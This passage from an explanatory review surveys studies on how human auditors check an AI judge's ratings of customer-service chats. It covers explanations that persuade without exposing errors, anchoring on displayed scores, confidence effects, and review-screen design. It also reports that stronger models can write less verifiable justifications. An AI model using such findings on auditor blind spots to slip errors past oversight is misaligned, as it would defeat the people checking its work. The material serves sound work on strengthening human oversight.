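| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
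|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both acceptance and correction. People who saw them were also more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time by design. But the evidence is weaker for better correction than for better accuracy. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the difference between 27.5% and 47.5% is 16 decisions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and correction, which may be a copying error, and it reports pairwise tests only for accuracy.

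The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. With written explanations from a model, people accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%, though these differences could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the text of a logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the premises. A verbal description of shapes is harder to compare with the shapes. But the studies also used different models, and the explanations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the puzzles may have been worse.

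Some criteria for conversations resemble the logic questions. An auditor can check the explanation "the agent never asked for a second proof of identity" against M2 and the company's rules. The explanation "the agent showed little empathy" gives the auditor a reason to look at M4, but the auditor can't check in the same way whether the score should be 2 or 4. The result for the logic questions is therefore stronger evidence that explanations help with factual criteria than with criteria that depend on taste.

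#### Measuring whether errors are visible

Zhu, Truong and colleagues propose a measure for this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). They call a justification verifiable if it lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. Their measure sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. It then averages the reader's accuracy with the justification over the four groups:

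v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Each v on the right is the accuracy in one group. Someone who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups with right answers and 0 in the two with wrong answers. Their average is 0.5 no matter how accurate the model is, so blind acceptance isn't rewarded. The measure also gives equal weight to the cases readers find hard and the ones they get right without help.

In the human part of the study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

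Three language models did much better with justifications, going from 55.0% to 84.8%. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many problems that the models had misjudged from the answer alone. But a justification may also be more useful to someone who couldn't have solved the problem, which would fit the fact-checking experiments, where participants lost the benefit with practice.

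Better models don't necessarily write justifications that are easier to verify. Zhu and colleagues used the three language models as readers and found that justifications from the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores on this measure. Training on preferences may contribute to this. Before this training, readers caught 71.7% of the difficult cases among one small model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, compared with 60.2% after it. A company that upgrades its judge could therefore get fewer wrong ratings, but its auditors could miss a larger share of them.

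Two methods that added new information helped, but rewriting the justifications in a different style or adding words that expressed the model's confidence did not. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewritten justification included the results of external fact-checking. In the refund chat, the equivalent would be showing the company's identity rule beside M2, which could reveal the missing proof to an auditor who had forgotten the rule.

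#### Feeling sure

Confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation only made people more confident, and their gain in accuracy came from the answer. Results were similar when people predicted GPT-4's answers from its explanations. Participants in the GloVE user study rated its rules as more useful but did not predict significantly better. If a vendor reports that auditors trust its explanations, a buyer should ask how many wrong ratings those auditors corrected.

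### Anchoring on a displayed score

A score can affect an auditor before they read any explanation of it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers often measure how far people move towards a piece of advice with the formula

weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose an auditor would have given the refund chat an 8, sees the judge's 6, and settles on 7. The weight is (7 − 8) / (6 − 8) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the auditor ignored the judge, and a weight of 1 would mean the auditor adopted its score.

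The best available evidence on numerical estimates comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimates made them more accurate on average, but influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did.

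In about 7% of the estimates made with the AI, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

Everyone did the task without the AI first, and no group repeated it without the AI, so some of the 7% may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two estimates of a difficult image. The task is also unlike rating a conversation, although both can involve choosing a number on a scale without an exact way to calculate it.

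Moving towards the AI judge's score isn't always a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But in an audit, the auditor's score is also supposed to test the judge. In the example above, the auditor's unaided score differs from the judge's by two points, but the company records a difference of only one. If many auditors adjust their scores like this, the judge will look more accurate than it is. Any bias it has, such as giving trainees lower scores, will also carry over into the corrected scores.

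### The effort of overruling a rating

Auditors may also accept a wrong rating because changing it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's suggestions but had written them themselves, with deliberate errors. Participants saw no explanations, so the experiment isolates the effects of the task and the people doing it.

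Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and this difference wasn't significant once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics, such as age and attitudes to AI.

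A review screen that lets auditors accept a score with one click but requires a written reason to change it creates a similar imbalance. A company could remove the difference in effort by asking for a short reason in both cases, but this might slow down the review of correct scores. Beck and colleagues didn't test this approach.

The type of error mattered much more:

| Error in the suggestion | Caught |
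|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

People usually didn't recognise the last kind of error, although they could have checked for it using the rules in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. The 31% figure may partly reflect how difficult the particular tables were. If auditors behave similarly, they will usually notice that a judge has misquoted M2 but often miss that one proof of identity isn't enough. Explanations that only make quotations easier to check would help with the errors that people already catch.

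People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did, even though the task had objectively correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. To measure how well its auditors catch mistakes, a company could insert ratings with known errors and count how many of each kind the auditors correct.

### What to show, and when

The fact-checking results are a reason to show evidence before the score, but they don't test that order directly, because people in the most successful group never saw the AI's verdict. A review screen could show the cited messages, ask the auditor for a rating, and then reveal the judge's score. The score couldn't influence the auditor's first rating but might influence the final one, so the company should keep both.

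An independent first rating goes further, because the auditor also chooses which messages to consider. Cohen and colleagues asked people for their own answers first in the three-stage experiment, but they had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so we can't tell from their results whether answering first helps. People were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer when they were more confident in their own, and each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%. This helps when the first answer is correct, but it also makes people less likely to correct a confident mistake.

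Research on other tasks suggests the same limit. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work found that making people think before they accept advice reduces their reliance on wrong advice, but doesn't make them better at telling it from right advice. An independent first rating is still useful data because it shows how the auditor would have scored the chat without help. It takes about as long as a full manual rating, so a contact centre might ask for one only on a random sample of chats and on disputed ones.

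The evidence on showing disagreement is mixed, and the source of the disagreement may explain why. In one version of the fact-checking experiment, people saw a complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The arguments didn't help when the AI was right or do harm when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. Since every sentence came with opposing arguments, the disagreement didn't indicate which sentences were doubtful.

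The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' explanations arose naturally, as did the inconsistencies between solutions in Zhu and colleagues' mathematical method, so either could be a sign that something was wrong with that particular answer. A tool could use real disagreement between raters in the same way. For the refund chat, it might report that one judge gave empathy a 2 because of M4 while another gave it a 6 because of M6. The auditor would then know which criterion and messages to examine. An average of 4 would hide the conflict. A bare list of probabilities would show it without the reasons, and probabilities didn't improve accuracy on the logic questions.

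None of these studies tested such a display on conversation ratings. Agreement between judges would again be weak evidence that a rating is right. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of unaided people. An auditor who hasn't yet seen any model's answer is therefore more likely than a second model to notice what the first model missed.
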